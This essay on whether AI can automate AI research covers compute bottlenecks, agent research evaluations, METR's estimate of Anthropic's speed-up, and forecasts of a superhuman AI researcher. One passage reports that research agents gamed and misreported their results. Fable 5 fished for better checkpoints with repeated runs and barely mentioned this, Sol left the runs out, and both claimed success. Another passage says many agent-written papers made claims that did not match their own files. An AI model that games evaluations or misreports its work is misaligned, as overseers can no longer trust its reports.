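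### Whether compute limits automated research

The calculation above ignores the compute that experiments need. If a laboratory automates its researchers but can't get more chips, the extra researchers may have nothing to run their ideas on. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows the pace of progress when labour ($L$) grows and compute ($K$) stays fixed, under two invented formulas. The first, $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, has an elasticity of 1. The second, $1/(0.55/L + 0.45/K)$, has an elasticity of 0.5.

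| Increase in labour | Pace, elasticity 1 | Pace, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 times | 2.2 times |

In the second case, no amount of automated labour can raise the pace above 2.2 times. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on four leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. Labour and compute replaced each other easily in the model that used total research compute, but were strong complements, as in the right-hand column, in the model that allowed for the growing size of the largest training runs.

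The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argued earlier in 2025 that automated research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. One reason to think so is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. But better algorithms also make the laboratory's best model more powerful for the same compute. If an experiment is informative only when it uses at least, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run, a laboratory with fixed hardware can run no more useful experiments than before, however efficient its algorithms become.

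Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, call the evidence mixed. They accept that, on the available data, a software-only acceleration looks impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest runs. But they note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. How well this works depends on whether small-model results hold on large models. A 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also lets AI speed up hardware research. In that model, growth can still accelerate without limit despite tasks that are hard to automate, provided that automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research.

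The claim that discoveries grow in proportion to compute complicates the case for a software-only acceleration. If computation is what limits research at a leading laboratory, as the argument of Xu and colleagues implies, then running more AI researchers on the same chips would add few discoveries, and the laboratory would need more hardware to make progress. For software alone to accelerate research, better models would have to raise the hit rate, make each discovery larger or get the same information from cheaper experiments. A plot from a single search with one set of models can't show whether better models do any of these things.

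### Tests of whole research projects

InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests more directly whether agents can produce the kind of advance that laboratories use. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results. Agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training, and Epoch compared the result with a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing baseline to beat.

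On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate 15%, and they think even this came from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. At ASI-Arch's rate of one discovery per 190 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours would have produced about 16 discoveries. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that a counted discovery can be far less useful than a good human-made method.

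Both agents also reported their work as a success. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol left them out. A survey based on agents' own claims would have counted both results as discoveries.

Access to the SDPO paper's method was not enough for models to match its results. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. They also say that recent models do far better than models would have a year ago.

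InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, which people already knew to be good. Human researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours on the same problem would often have found nothing comparable, so the 15% doesn't measure agents against a typical human project. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) covers many more methods, with 456 attempts based on 152 papers that a leading conference chose for talks. Given similar background, the agents often failed to reach the human authors' key decisions. That is weaker evidence of poor research, since a different decision might have worked equally well.

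*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 117 finished papers written by three agents. The agents received short guidelines and 13 topics in computer science, then chose their own questions and ran experiments. Automated reviewers gave lower scores when they could check the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues judged that no paper reached the standard of a top conference. About half had too little experimental evidence, for example a single small dataset or only one random seed. The share of papers whose claims didn't match the agent's own files ranged from 5% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to 77% for Kimi Code.

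Zhang and colleagues also conclude that compute is not the bottleneck. They gave Codex much faster chips and had it repeat the eight topics that needed graphics processors, with three papers per topic. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. With 24 papers in each group, that small drop could be chance. The size of the hardware increase is unclear because they mention one H100 chip in one place and eight in another. Codex was also the agent most inclined to design small pilot studies, which would leave much of the extra capacity unused.

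This doesn't contradict Yamada and colleagues' finding that papers from The AI Scientist improved with more compute. Their system made sure the compute went into more experiments, whereas Codex decided for itself what to run. An agent that plans too few experiments gains little from faster chips, so the return on compute depends partly on the agent's judgement.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The evidence from inside a leading laboratory looks quite different. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in autumn 2026, where they had access to internal data and drew on about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).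 METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

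METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the group was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

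Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Training compute is only part of a laboratory's total, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses the formula from the left-hand column above, with labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both had doubled, the pace would have doubled too, but labour would account for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Some of that labour would come from new staff rather than AI, and Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half.

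The two sides are partly answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then removing the AI would also have removed the reason to buy that compute. But if a regulator had frozen research compute, Anthropic would have lost much of the acceleration even with the same AI.

A measured speed-up like METR's already accounts for the steps that a discovery count leaves out. Changes that overlapped or failed on large models don't raise the index, and large improvements raise it more than small ones. But the index also reflects everything else the laboratory did, including hiring and improving its data, and a change can affect the index only after the laboratory has built a model that includes that change.

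It also can't show how progress responds to compute. If a laboratory doubled its pace while using four times as much compute for experiments, progress per GPU-hour would have halved. The pace could also have doubled because agents fixed bugs faster, with no change in how many experiments led to a discovery. A search like ASI-Arch's could produce twice as many rival layer designs without making the laboratory any faster.

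### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", based its latest forecast largely on METR's report. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their expected dates had barely moved. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought those dates forward sharply. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

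The group converted METR's figures into a speed-up caused by AI alone, which it put at 1.7 times. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. The group's existing model of AI progress simulates many possible futures, and the group kept only those in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In the median remaining future, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. Also requiring that the speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May made the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

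The forecast is sensitive to the number used for filtering, as the same conversion shows for other values that METR and Tadepalli consider plausible.

| Total speed-up | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

Filtering is also less reliable when the evidence is this surprising. Before METR's report, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The filter therefore keeps only futures that were very unlikely under the model, and these may have unusual settings that also make later progress fast. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out what was wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations are less prone to this problem, and most of them still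 point to 2027, though one relies on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high.
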